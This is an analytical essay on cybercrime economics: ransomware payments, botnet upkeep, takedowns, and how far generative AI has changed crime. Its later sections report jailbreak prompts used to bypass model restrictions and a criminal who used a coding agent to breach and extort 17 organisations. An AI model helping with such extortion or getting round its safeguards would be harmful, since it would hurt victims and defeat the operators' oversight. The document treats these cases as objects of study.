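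The 28% is less reliable than the revenue figure because it is based partly on the number of victims that criminals claim on their own websites, and they have been reposting old victims and copying names from one another's lists. In the same series, Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives a payment rate of 63.8% for 2024, which would mean that the rate more than halved in a year. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, has seen a smaller decline among its clients. Their payment rate moved between 25% and 35% before dropping to about 20% at the end of 2025, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

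Estimates of a typical ransom vary even more. Chainalysis's median is $59,556 for 2025 and Coveware's is $325,000 for the last quarter of that year, while Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations that had suffered an attack, gives $769,000. Chainalysis counts small payments that would never reach a professional negotiator. American banks' reports to the US Treasury give some independent support for the downward trend in revenue. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) puts the ransoms in those reports at $734 million in 2024, a third less than in 2023, although the number of incidents hardly changed.

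Extorting many victims for modest sums can still be profitable. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira group used one vulnerability to attack record numbers of mid-sized companies in July and August 2025. The attacks cost little and the demands were fairly low, but the victims paid more often than average. This counts against the simple rule that more labour per victim means more money. However, Akira's attacks were still human-operated, and the group encrypted files.

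The CL0P gang went further towards automation. It buys an exploit for an unpublished flaw in a widely used file-transfer product, uses it to steal data from every company it can reach, and demands payment from all of them without encrypting anything. Coveware estimates that about 25% of more than 100 victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021. That campaign probably earned tens of millions of dollars from an exploit that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand. In early 2023, nearly 20% of 100 to 150 victims paid. Later that year, CL0P reached 2,000 to 3,000 organisations through a product called MOVEit, and about 2.5% paid. In the 2024 campaign, Coveware recorded no payments.

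Coveware concludes that the economics got worse with every campaign, but by its own numbers MOVEit may have been an exception. A payment rate of 2.5% would mean 50 to 75 paying victims, compared with 20 to 30 in the previous campaign, so the larger number of victims may have more than made up for the lower rate. These estimates are rough, because they rest on Coveware's own cases and the MOVEit total includes organisations that the theft affected only indirectly. The 2024 result is less ambiguous, since none of the several hundred victims paid.

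Victims have good reason to refuse to pay when a criminal has only copied their data. A company that buys a decryption key can test it on a file, but it cannot check that a criminal has deleted a copy. When the police took over the LockBit group's servers in 2024, they found data that LockBit had promised paying victims it would delete. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records through the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid for their deletion, and a second group then turned out to have samples, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Of Coveware's clients who faced only the threat of publication, 15% paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Even so, extortionists are relying on that threat more often. Encryption featured in 78% of the extortion cases that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 handled in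 2025, down from around 90% or more, according to its report *Out of the Crypt*.

Meanwhile, the average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 at the beginning of 2023 to $439 three years later, according to figures from the company Darkweb IQ quoted by Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ blames an oversupply, which it attributes partly to automation and AI-assisted tools. Brokers received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware victims paid. Ordinary access is now cheap, much as stolen bank passwords were, but access that comes with control of a whole company's network is still expensive.

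The largest recent payments went to a group that automates very little. The average ransom among Coveware's clients nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. A handful of very large payments raised the average, and Coveware attributes the increase mainly to Silent Ransom, a group that steals confidential files from prominent law firms. Its members phone employees and pretend to be from the IT department. In some recent cases they have gone to the office, persuaded staff that they were there for routine maintenance, and copied the files from the firm's computers.

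## What limited the growth of automated crime?

The Mirai botnet never held more than about 600,000 devices at once, at a time when several billion were online. This was partly because most of the others lacked the weakness it used. But criminals also left a great many vulnerable people and machines alone, even though in theory an attacker who spends almost nothing per victim should keep going until no vulnerable machine is left.

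### The work of keeping a botnet running

A *booter* is a website that floods other people's internet connections with traffic for a fee. Many of its customers are video-game players who want to knock an opponent out of a match. Customers need no technical skill, but the booter's staff have to rent servers (dozens at the largest services), configure them, move them when a hosting company throws them out, and answer customers whose payments failed or who can't work the website.

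For *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Collier, Clayton and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran booters and searched an archive of 25 forums and chat channels with more than 70 million posts. The interviewees spent most of their time on routine maintenance. Moderators of criminal forums do similar work, reading through hundreds of posts and abuse reports, often unpaid or for around $20 a month.

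The people doing this work mostly lacked the skill to automate it, even though much of it looks easy to automate. They could buy attack software and follow rules of thumb for keeping it online without understanding why those rules worked. They also depended on companies such as PayPal and Discord, which kept shutting down their accounts. One booter had a script that tracked the balance in each of its payment accounts and alerted staff when one was full.

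The cost formula C(N) = F + cN covers setup and each additional victim, but not this labour. Maintenance needs a term of its own:

C(N, T) = F + mT + cN

T is the number of months the operation runs, and m is the monthly cost of running it. Conti's monthly wage budget of $146,294 is part of m. An operator can reduce c almost to zero and still need money or patience to cover m every month.

Small operators seem to lose patience before anything else stops them. One provider had to scan for usable machines and filter the results every four hours, and he quit after almost a year. Somebody else wrote in a chat channel, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it." Another provider, however, enjoyed the job because it was "autopilot" and he could smoke marijuana while doing it.

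A booter can quickly lose its reputation and then its customers when the person who manages its servers leaves, and competent replacements are scarce. The loss can also affect other booters, since many resell capacity from larger ones. One provider said 70% of his attack power came from other sites.

The eleven interviews are evidence of what the work involves and why some people come to hate it, but not of how many operators quit from boredom or how much crime this prevented. The interviewees had answered requests posted on booter websites and chat channels, so the sample excludes anyone careful enough to ignore a stranger's invitation, and the public forums cover mostly low-level crime. Collier and colleagues use other people's research to extend their conclusions to criminal hosting companies. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the team's summary of a later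 version of the study, states that people leave cybercrime through burnout far more often than through the justice system. That may well be true, but supporting a claim about proportions requires a count of departures rather than interviews.

Burnout is also a weaker explanation for the gangs that earned most. Conti's junior staff burned out too, and the group hired more.

### Attacks that work and lose money

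People reuse passwords and put off updates for months, yet most come to no harm in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues that an attacker who targets everyone at once tries the same method on the whole population, because finding each person's weakest point would cost too much. His income therefore depends on how well the population resists that method overall. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defence. They argue that the usual security advice, which treats a person's defences as only as strong as their weakest link, does not describe this kind of attacker.

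An attack can become unprofitable even if only some of its potential victims protect themselves. Suppose an attack costs 15 cents per person targeted and takes $2,000 from one target in 10,000. Tried on a million people, it succeeds 100 times and brings in $200,000, for a profit of $50,000. Now suppose that 30% of those people, spread evenly through the population, protect themselves against it. The attacker can't tell who they are, so he still spends $150,000 but takes only $140,000. He therefore gives up, which spares the other 700,000 people even though they are as careless as before.

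A researcher could still demonstrate the trick successfully on one of those 700,000. For a criminal, though, the attack has to pay on average:

Y × V > c + F/N

As before, Y is the share of attacks that succeed and V is the average amount taken per success. A demonstration shows that Y is above zero, which is much weaker than showing that the left side is larger than the right. Florêncio and Herley conclude that many attacks can't be made profitable even when many profitable targets exist.

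The argument explains why attacks that cost at least a few cents per person didn't happen. It is a much weaker explanation of why spam didn't grow further, because Storm's operators paid almost nothing per email.

The fixed cost of developing an exploit can also protect people who use unpopular software. Suppose an exploit costs $20,000 to develop, and the program has 500 users, each worth $10 to a thief. Even an attack that succeeded against every user would lose $15,000. Carlini and colleagues made a simple model of this in 2025, which lucavauda summarises in the blog post *Failure got cheap*. They argue that language models could cut the cost of finding and exploiting flaws enough to make thousands of niche programs worth attacking. If so, people now protected by their software's obscurity would lose that protection without having changed anything.

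### Mirai as a start-up

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues analyse cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. Their framework has six stages: the preconditions that make a crime possible, the barriers to entry, the pathways to scale, the bottlenecks, the reasons defenders are weak, and the saturation that finally ends growth. Criminals lack the outside investment that legitimate founders often have, so they must pay for new products out of their profits.

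Mirai faced few early obstacles. The preconditions existed because manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of cameras, recorders and routers with standard passwords, and gamers were already paying for attacks. The barrier to entry was low because an older malware family, BASHLITE, had already broken into devices by trying six usernames and 14 passwords. According to Antonakakis and colleagues, Mirai added a faster way of searching for devices and the passwords of particular consumer models. The barrier fell further when Mirai's source code became public. Mirai could scale because infected devices searched for more devices to infect.

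The servers were one bottleneck, since somebody had to keep them online. Limited demand may have been another. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 Mirai attacks between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, or about 100 a day across all the operators they could observe. A Mirai attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website exceeded 600 gigabits per second, among the largest on record at the time. Few customers needed an attack that large. If 20,000 cameras were enough to knock a game server offline, a customer had no reason to pay for 20,000 more.

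Defenses were weak because the owners of infected devices had little reason to act. A camera still works while it takes part in an attack. Many of these devices also had no convenient way to receive security updates. Defense falls largely to internet providers, who can see the traffic but don't control the device. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) examined more than four years of data and still found Mirai's variants among the dominant families.

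Saturation came early, at 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of September 2016. One reason is that Mirai did not survive a restart. The spread equation in its simple form assumes that an infected machine stays infected, but if machines drop out at a rate r, it becomes

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − ra

The infected share, a, stops growing when the two terms on the right cancel, at a = 1 − r/K. As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected device initially finds two new ones a day, and half of the infected devices restart daily. The botnet levels off at three-quarters of the vulnerable devices. If restarts became four times as common, r would equal K and the botnet would die out. The operator can keep the botnet large only by searching constantly or adding a new way to infect devices, as one Mirai variant did in November with its exploit for home routers.

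### Rivals on the same machine

Two botnets on the same camera compete for its one slow processor and one internet connection. After Mirai infected a device, it stopped the services through which it had logged in, so rivals couldn't get in the same way until the device restarted. It also killed any rival malware it recognised, including Qbot, .anime and other versions of Mirai.

Once anyone could copy the source code, operators competed for largely the same devices. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted the control servers they found into 33 groups that seemed to share infrastructure. If 33 operators had divided the peak population of 600,000 equally, each would have had about 18,000 devices. The real division was surely less even, but each operator had to maintain their own servers, so total labour grew faster than the number of captured devices.

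Not all criminals remove rivals' programs from the devices they infect. Pay-per-install services put several customers' programs on one PC, which made sense because they earned a fee for each. An attack-for-hire operator who needs a device's whole connection has more reason to keep others off it.

Booters compete for customers as well as machines. When one goes offline, its users quickly try another, and forum administrators have to defend their sites against traffic floods from rival forums. Cheated buyers also can't go to court. One booter user complained that he waited more than a week for a server, got half of what he had paid for, and was blocked when he asked for a refund. Collier and colleagues count this lack of trust, along with shortages of skill and money, among the barriers to truly mass-scale criminal markets.

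Criminals can partly overcome this limit by forming stable organisations. Lusthaus (2025) gives the examples of DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, and Kaseya, a software company. He calls some of these organisations cybercriminal firms. A firm can grow much larger than a lone botnet operator, but it needs the paid staff and managers that automation was supposed to make unnecessary.

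### Conficker after its operators left

Defenders can cut an operator off from a botnet by taking over the domain names that its machines contact. They point the names at their own server, called a *sinkhole*, which records each machine that connects but sends it no commands. Researchers did this to Torpig for ten days after buying domain names that its machines were going to contact, and defenders did it to the Conficker worm for years.

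*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) gives a long-term account of the Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. An update to the worm on 29 December let it spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker also made infected machines harder to repair by switching off Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocking the websites of security companies.

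Early versions of Conficker tried 250 new domain names every day. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the registries that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block all of these names. In March the group made two small errors, which the operators used to move some of the machines to a new version. That version generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly from one machine to another. Buying that many names would have been far too expensive, but the registries could block them without anyone paying for them.

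Conficker made money at least once, although it is sometimes described as a botnet that never earned anything. On 9 April 2009 the updated machines received a fake antivirus program, which was sold for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it. In 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind it. The ring had taken $72 million, though some of that may have come from people who never had Conficker.

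Conficker's operators were probably just paid for each installation. American and British machines reportedly fetched 10 to 18 cents each, or $100,000 to $180,000 per million, and machines elsewhere fetched less. The arrests do not seem to have included the worm's creators. Cluley wrote in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that they were still at large and that, as far as he knew, nobody had collected Microsoft's $250,000 reward.

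The Conficker botnet kept growing after its operators abandoned it. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported well over 6 million infected machines a year after April 2009. In most countries the number peaked around the end of 2010, some 20 months after the fake antivirus campaign. The worm needed no instructions to copy itself, so it kept spreading until it ran out of vulnerable machines.

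Asghari and colleagues used almost six years of sinkhole records to measure the decline. They tried standard epidemic models, but those assume that rates of infection and recovery stay constant, which is hard to believe over six years. They settled on a simpler description, in which the number of infected machines after the peak is

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − P))

Across 62 countries, the median rate of decline was about 0.9% a week. At that rate, the botnet shrank by 37% a year and took about 18 months to halve. In the slowest countries it shrank by 23% a year, and in the fastest by more than half. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak. At the median rate, it would take almost ten more years for that number to fall to 10,000.

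Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes in which internet providers warned infected customers and helped them clean their computers, but infections there declined no faster than in other countries. If the programmes had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54). Many of the infected machines ran Windows XP, an old operating system, and infections seem to have declined more slowly than people replaced their XP computers.

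Some providers may have ignored the warnings because a botnet without an operator looked harmless. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, because machines infected with Conficker were vulnerable to other malware. Over six weeks, about 15% of the internet addresses that contacted the sinkhole for another botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole data. Such comparisons are less reliable because home internet addresses change, and matching the addresses day by day gives a lower figure of 6%.

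Conficker could still infect computers long after its operators had lost the ability to control them. Defenders could not send it a command to delete itself, because it accepted only authenticated commands. By the time infections peaked, millions of computers were using electricity and bandwidth to run a program that made no money for anyone.

### Seizures and comebacks

GameOver Zeus, a banking botnet, used peer-to-peer control, so police could not shut it down by seizing a single server. In June 2014 the FBI, European police and security researchers sent the infected machines false peer addresses, which redirected them to a sinkhole, a server the investigators controlled. The investigators also took over the botnet's backup domain names and seized servers used to run CryptoLocker, the ransomware it had been distributing.

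Within about six weeks, criminals were spreading a new version of GameOver Zeus without the peer-to-peer network, but they had to rebuild the botnet from new infections. CryptoLocker did not recover. Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. Nearly 1.9 million addresses still contacted the sinkhole over six weeks at the end of 2014, although the number of infected machines was lower. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari points out that even a small percentage of the internet's computers "turns into millions".

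Emotet was easier to remove from victims' machines because the police could send it instructions. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to their own. German police then distributed an update that made Emotet uninstall itself on 25 April. The botnet was gone for about ten months, until computers infected with Trickbot, which belonged to an allied group, began installing Emotet again in November. Cleaning the machines had destroyed the existing botnet, but the operators still had the software and their business partners.

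LockBit, a ransomware group, depended more on affiliates than on captured machines. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and took over the website where the group published stolen files. They then used the site to publish information about LockBit. The group had a new site running within a week, but the police also had records of its affiliates. In May they named the man they believed to be its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. The National Crime Agency said the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and Chainalysis later estimated that payments to the group dropped by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

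LockBit replaced its servers in days, but the damage to its reputation lasted much longer. Affiliates can choose among several ransomware groups and have good reason to avoid one whose records the police hold. LockBit was still trying to recover in September 2025, when it released a new version of its software. But many of its former affiliates could work for other groups, so the fall in LockBit's income overstates how much crime the operation prevented.

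The large takedowns of 2025 mostly targeted services that supply other criminals. In May, Microsoft and several governments seized about 2,300 domain names from Lumma, a password-stealing program that Microsoft had found on 394,000 computers in two months. By July, Lumma's activity had nearly returned to its earlier level. Also in May, police in Europe and North America took down about 300 servers and 650 domains used by malware that gives ransomware gangs initial access to victims' computers. One of the targets, DanaBot, returned in November. That month, another round of the police campaign took down more than 1,000 servers, many of them used by Rhadamanthys, a competitor of Lumma.

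In 2026 investigators turned to the trade in household internet connections. In January Google disrupted IPIDEA, a large seller of residential proxies, and in March American, German and Canadian authorities took down servers behind the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. This cut the operators off from the infected devices, but owners still have to secure or replace their insecure routers and television boxes before another botnet infects them.

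## How much has generative AI changed crime of this kind so far?

Most of the botnets and ransomware businesses described so far are older than generative AI, and much of what they used is still for sale. A person with no technical skill can pay a booter service to knock a website offline or buy access to a company's network. If the same person gets a language model to write working malware, the model may only have saved them the cost of buying it, even though the danger looks new.

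*Marginal capability* is what an attacker can do with generative AI beyond what existing tools and services already allowed. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought this kind of comparison into the AI debate in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone who claims openly released AI models pose a risk should first establish how large the threat is without them and how well existing defences work, and then assess what the models add and how hard that would be to defend against.

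For a criminal who wants money, the comparison is

M = P(tools + AI) − P(tools)

where P is the profit the criminal can expect and M is the part that AI adds. A demonstration in which a model writes malware shows at most that P(AI) is above zero. If the model only replaces something the criminal would otherwise have bought, M can't be more than the price of that thing plus the trouble of finding it.

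| What the attacker needs | Who already supplies it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 infected home PCs | Pay-per-install service | $7 to $180 |
| A Monero miner disguised from antivirus software | Forum seller | $35 on average |
| A way into a company's network | Initial access broker | $439 on average |
| Someone to work through that network and install ransomware | Affiliate | Often 80% of the ransom |

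*Prices from earlier sections, reported between 2010 and 2026.*

The size of M depends less on how impressive a model is than on what it replaces. A model that writes a perfect miner saves its user about $35, but one that could do an affiliate's job would be worth most of a ransom.

### What criminals tell one another

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects posts from underground forums in an archive called CrimeBB. Three researchers at British universities searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having a language model write software from plain-language requests. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

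That is too many to read, so the researchers took three samples. They drew 300 threads at random and another 300 from across the topics a statistical model had found. Then a language model running on their own computers labelled every thread. It put 97.3% of them under "other" and picked out 2,603 as about AI-assisted coding or hacking. Two of the researchers read all three samples, and one of them then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

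The language model was only partly reliable at selecting and labelling threads. About a fifth of the threads it picked were irrelevant, and its finer labels, such as whether AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong. Its selection would also have been misleading on its own, because it consisted of long conversations about vibe coding. The random sample showed that forum members used AI far more often for other things.

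Beginners gained little from generative AI. Many asked for free access to "dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as having no safety restrictions, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had learned to hack or built a working tool with one. After one much-publicised chatbot left the market, people claiming to be its developers wrote that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results from a free model. Interest in these products fell from early 2024. Users turned to *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a mainstream model's restrictions, but by the end of that year they were complaining that a jailbreak usually stopped working within days.

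People who could already program found ordinary chatbots useful, mostly for the same dull tasks that other programmers use them for. They also warned that a user who can't read code won't know which part has broken or what to ask the model to fix. For attacks, most forum members still used ready-made scripts, which sellers often give away once the scripts become less effective. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability.

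Criminals took up AI most readily in work that was already automated. Some used it to fill websites with text that would attract visitors from search engines, then sold advertising on the pages. A forum member explained how to copy a list of local doctors from a directory and have a model turn each entry into sentences, producing hundreds of pages that a search engine is less likely to treat as empty. Others used models to make social-media bots sound human, or to write e-books for sale. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and someone still had to edit the text and publish it slowly enough to avoid a ban.

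AI was also hurting some of the same businesses. Search engines now answer many questions with an AI summary, so fewer people click through to pages with advertisements. Romance fraudsters complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them, and that those who remained had become more suspicious. In these trades M could be negative, because AI makes each message cheaper but reduces the number of people worth sending it to.

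The researchers found hardly any discussion up to the end of 2025 of using AI agents to set up servers, run booters, manage botnets or cash out. Forum members were using AI to reduce the cost per victim, which had been close to zero for years in most of these schemes, and were hardly using it for the tedious work of keeping an operation running.

### A gang in a box, or a faster typist

The researchers compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the first, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a Japanese science-fiction series, a single person runs a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" in which AI agents do most of what a criminal now buys from separate specialists. People would still have to maintain the agents and deal with the police and rivals. Competition for machines and customers would probably get fiercer, as it did when dozens of operators started running Mirai.

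In the second future, "vibercrime", skilled criminals write code somewhat faster and manage more projects at once, while newcomers produce too much poor software that they don't understand and that is full of security holes. Cybercrime otherwise continues as before.

The forums looked more like the second, but less dramatic than either. The researchers advise governments and companies not to panic. They also credit the restrictions AI companies place on their models. Each may be easy to get around once, but having to repeat the workaround every week makes it hard to build a business on it.

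A second search, covering everything up to 10 July 2026, found 175,290 threads. That is 77,000 more in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the three years before, although the archive may also have grown. That year, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as ordinary programmers did at about the same time. Some began using agents for administration and maintenance, which AI had not previously affected. They also discussed residential proxies more often, because websites were getting better at blocking automated visitors. Botnets such as Kimwolf sell these proxies, so AI may be raising demand for captured household connections even where it isn't used to capture them.

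Higher productivity did not clearly make people rich. In 2026, a typical complaint came from someone who had built software with AI's help but could not find a buyer. Freelance prices fell as more people offered the same work. The researchers suggest that the largest effect on crime could come from legitimate programmers who lose their jobs and drift into fraud.

These findings come from forums that anyone can join, where most of the crime discussed is petty. A group like Conti organised its work in private chats, and a state's hackers have no reason to post at all. People who have found something profitable may also keep it to themselves. The researchers reply that criminals sell tools and tutorials whenever a new method works, and that "AI" would be excellent advertising, so a real breakthrough should have produced a market by now. This argument is reasonable for methods that can be packaged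 and sold, but weaker for a capable group that makes more by using a method than by selling it. The evidence for 2026 is also more limited, because the researchers read only 575 threads from the later search.

The three researchers have no security product to sell. But two of them also worked on an earlier interview study of booter staff that described cybercrime as boring, and the new findings fit that view.

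### The extortionist with a coding agent

AI companies keep records of conversations with their models, so they can see misuse that doesn't appear on the forums. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, reported that it had stopped a criminal who was using Claude Code, a command-line coding agent, to break into victims' networks. The operation hit at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot*, the criminal encrypted nothing, but threatened to publish stolen records and in some cases demanded half a million dollars.

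According to Anthropic's report, Claude also went through the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. At Conti, a team of researchers did this by hand.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge, in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, that a single person could now do what would otherwise have required perhaps a team of sophisticated actors. This is the right comparison for judging what AI adds, because it sets a criminal with AI against criminals without it. But it is Klein's judgement, and nobody measured how long the same person would have taken with ordinary tools.

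Seventeen victims in a month is a lot for one person but few compared with CL0P, which reached thousands of organisations through MOVEit. However, CL0P had to buy an expensive exploit that worked only on organisations using that one product. An agent that can deal with 17 different networks one after another replaces the skilled hours that an affiliate spends on each victim, which are the most expensive item in the table above.

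At the 15% payment rate that Coveware recorded in 2026 for clients facing only a threat of publication, two or three of the 17 victims would have paid the extortionist. Victims usually negotiate, but even if each had paid the full $500,000, the total would have been at most $1.5 million. That is a large income for one person but less than 1% of what Conti took in 2021.

Anthropic's report also described someone who sold ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the encryption, or the code to evade antivirus software, without Claude. The forum researchers had looked for low-skilled newcomers like him and found none. The two accounts can both be right, because a seller has no reason to tell customers that he can't program. Anyone reading his advertisement would take him for an ordinary malware dealer, but Anthropic could see him asking Claude for help.

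The kits gave buyers little they couldn't already get, since ransomware groups had licensed their software to affiliates for years. AI changed who could supply it. More suppliers may mean lower prices, but software was never the scarce part of human-operated ransomware, and a buyer still has much to do before collecting a ransom.

The report is embarrassing for Anthropic because criminals used its product to extort emergency services, but it also advertises how capable the product is and how carefully the company watches for abuse. It covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed on its own models, so it can't show how common such cases are. It does establish that one person could use a commercial agent for most stages of an extortion campaign as early as mid-2025.

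Also that summer, researchers at the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype from New York University, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The program used a language model to write new attack code on each machine. ESET maintained that it was still the first known example of its kind, but that doesn't show that criminals had used such a program.

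The prototype used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for one complete attack, or roughly 70 cents at commercial prices. Running another copy of existing ransomware costs nothing, so the prototype would be worth paying for only if it added something, such as code that varies enough to escape antivirus software. Such code could replace some of the work of Conti's testers, whose pay was small compared with the affiliates' share.

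### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

An April 2025 working paper from MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security made a much larger claim. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that criminals who used AI carried out 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024. The trade press repeated the claim. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic was not theoretical.

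Siegel and colleagues counted 2,272 of 2,811 attacks as AI-driven. Their paper lists eight groups that it calls AI-enabled, led by LockBit with 815 attacks, and the eight groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers therefore counted every attack by a listed group as AI-driven. Under this method, one LockBit affiliate using a chatbot to correct the English in a ransom note would have been enough to count all 815 LockBit attacks.

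A second table in the paper gives yearly totals for the ten most active "AI-associated" groups, which are the original eight plus Play and Medusa. Their attacks in 2024 add up to 2,811, exactly the total the paper gives for all recorded ransomware. So the well-known percentage appears to be the share of attacks by ten hand-picked groups that came from eight of them. It can't be a share of all ransomware, because the total leaves out every other gang.

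The evidence that the groups used AI was thin as well. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the American government advisories that Siegel and colleagues cite mentions AI. Their paper calls WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered, although both worms date from 2017 and followed fixed instructions. It also gives Conti as an example of AI-powered ransomware that finds a victim's backups before striking. But Conti's leaked chats, which end before ChatGPT existed, show salaried people and affiliates doing that sort of work.

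MIT took the paper off its website after security researchers criticized it in the autumn of 2025. One of the critics, Kevin Beaumont, called it almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, also mocked it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration and sells protection against such attacks. Siegel said the purpose had been to draw attention to attackers' growing use of AI, and that a revised version was on its way.

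Even with sound arithmetic, the paper would not have measured how much AI added to the groups' capability. If all eight groups had used AI every day, one would still need to know how many of the 2,272 attacks would have happened without it. By the paper's own count, LockBit's attacks fell from 1,151 in 2023 to 815 in 2024, a period in which AI was supposed to be transforming its activity. The police operation of February 2024 is the likelier reason for the fall, so a group's attack total is weak evidence of what its tools contributed.

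### Seven scenarios out of nine

Forecasters have tried to do the comparison properly by estimating the harm with and without AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' crimes to operations by states. Each model multiplies four numbers:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

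The equation is close to Herley's reward, N × Y × V, but it splits the number of attacks into two factors and uses damage to the victim instead of the criminal's income. Because the four factors multiply, expected harm would slightly more than double if AI raised each by 20%.

An attack has to get through a series of steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. If six steps each work 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI made one of those steps certain, that would rise to about 17%. But perfecting a step that already works 95% of the time raises the overall chance by only about a twentieth. This illustrates the forum researchers' main point, that AI has helped most with tasks at which criminals already rarely failed.

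Murray and colleagues estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI, then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best models of the time, and rose much further with a model that could reliably solve everything in both tests. All four factors contributed to the increase. The results did not establish whether beginners or experts generally gain more.

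Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for only one of the scenarios. Language models generated the estimates for the rest, and one person checked them for implausible values. Where the two sets of estimates overlapped, they agreed fairly well on probabilities, but the models' estimates showed a smaller increase in quantities such as the number of attackers. The experts also disagreed widely with one another about those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and offer them so that people can see precisely where they disagree.

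Cybench and BountyBench also measure technical skill, which is not what limits most of the crimes in this history. Criminals have to recruit money mules, for example, or persuade a law firm to pay for the deletion of data that may never be deleted. A higher score doesn't show that a model can help with either task.

### What if anyone could write the next WannaCry?

Technical skill probably is the limit for one crime, attacks using worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that one step in making such a worm is much harder than all the others, often by a factor of ten or more. That step is developing an "elite exploit", which must spread without any action by a user, let the attacker run code with high privileges, and work against very widely used software.

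The history of computer worms offers rough evidence of what could happen if AI made them easier to build. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Software then became more secure, and the recent major attacks came from states. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers leak made working exploits, the hardest component to develop, freely available to anyone, and WannaCry and NotPetya followed within weeks. If AI could supply such exploits on request, Halstead and Righetti expect that many people would be willing to use them.

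To quantify this, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents first estimated the risk assuming AI stopped improving. They then imagined that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. They also assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

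Under those assumptions, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In Halstead and Righetti's own risk model, which counts only the first major worm of the year, expected damage rises by about $1 billion to $10 billion.

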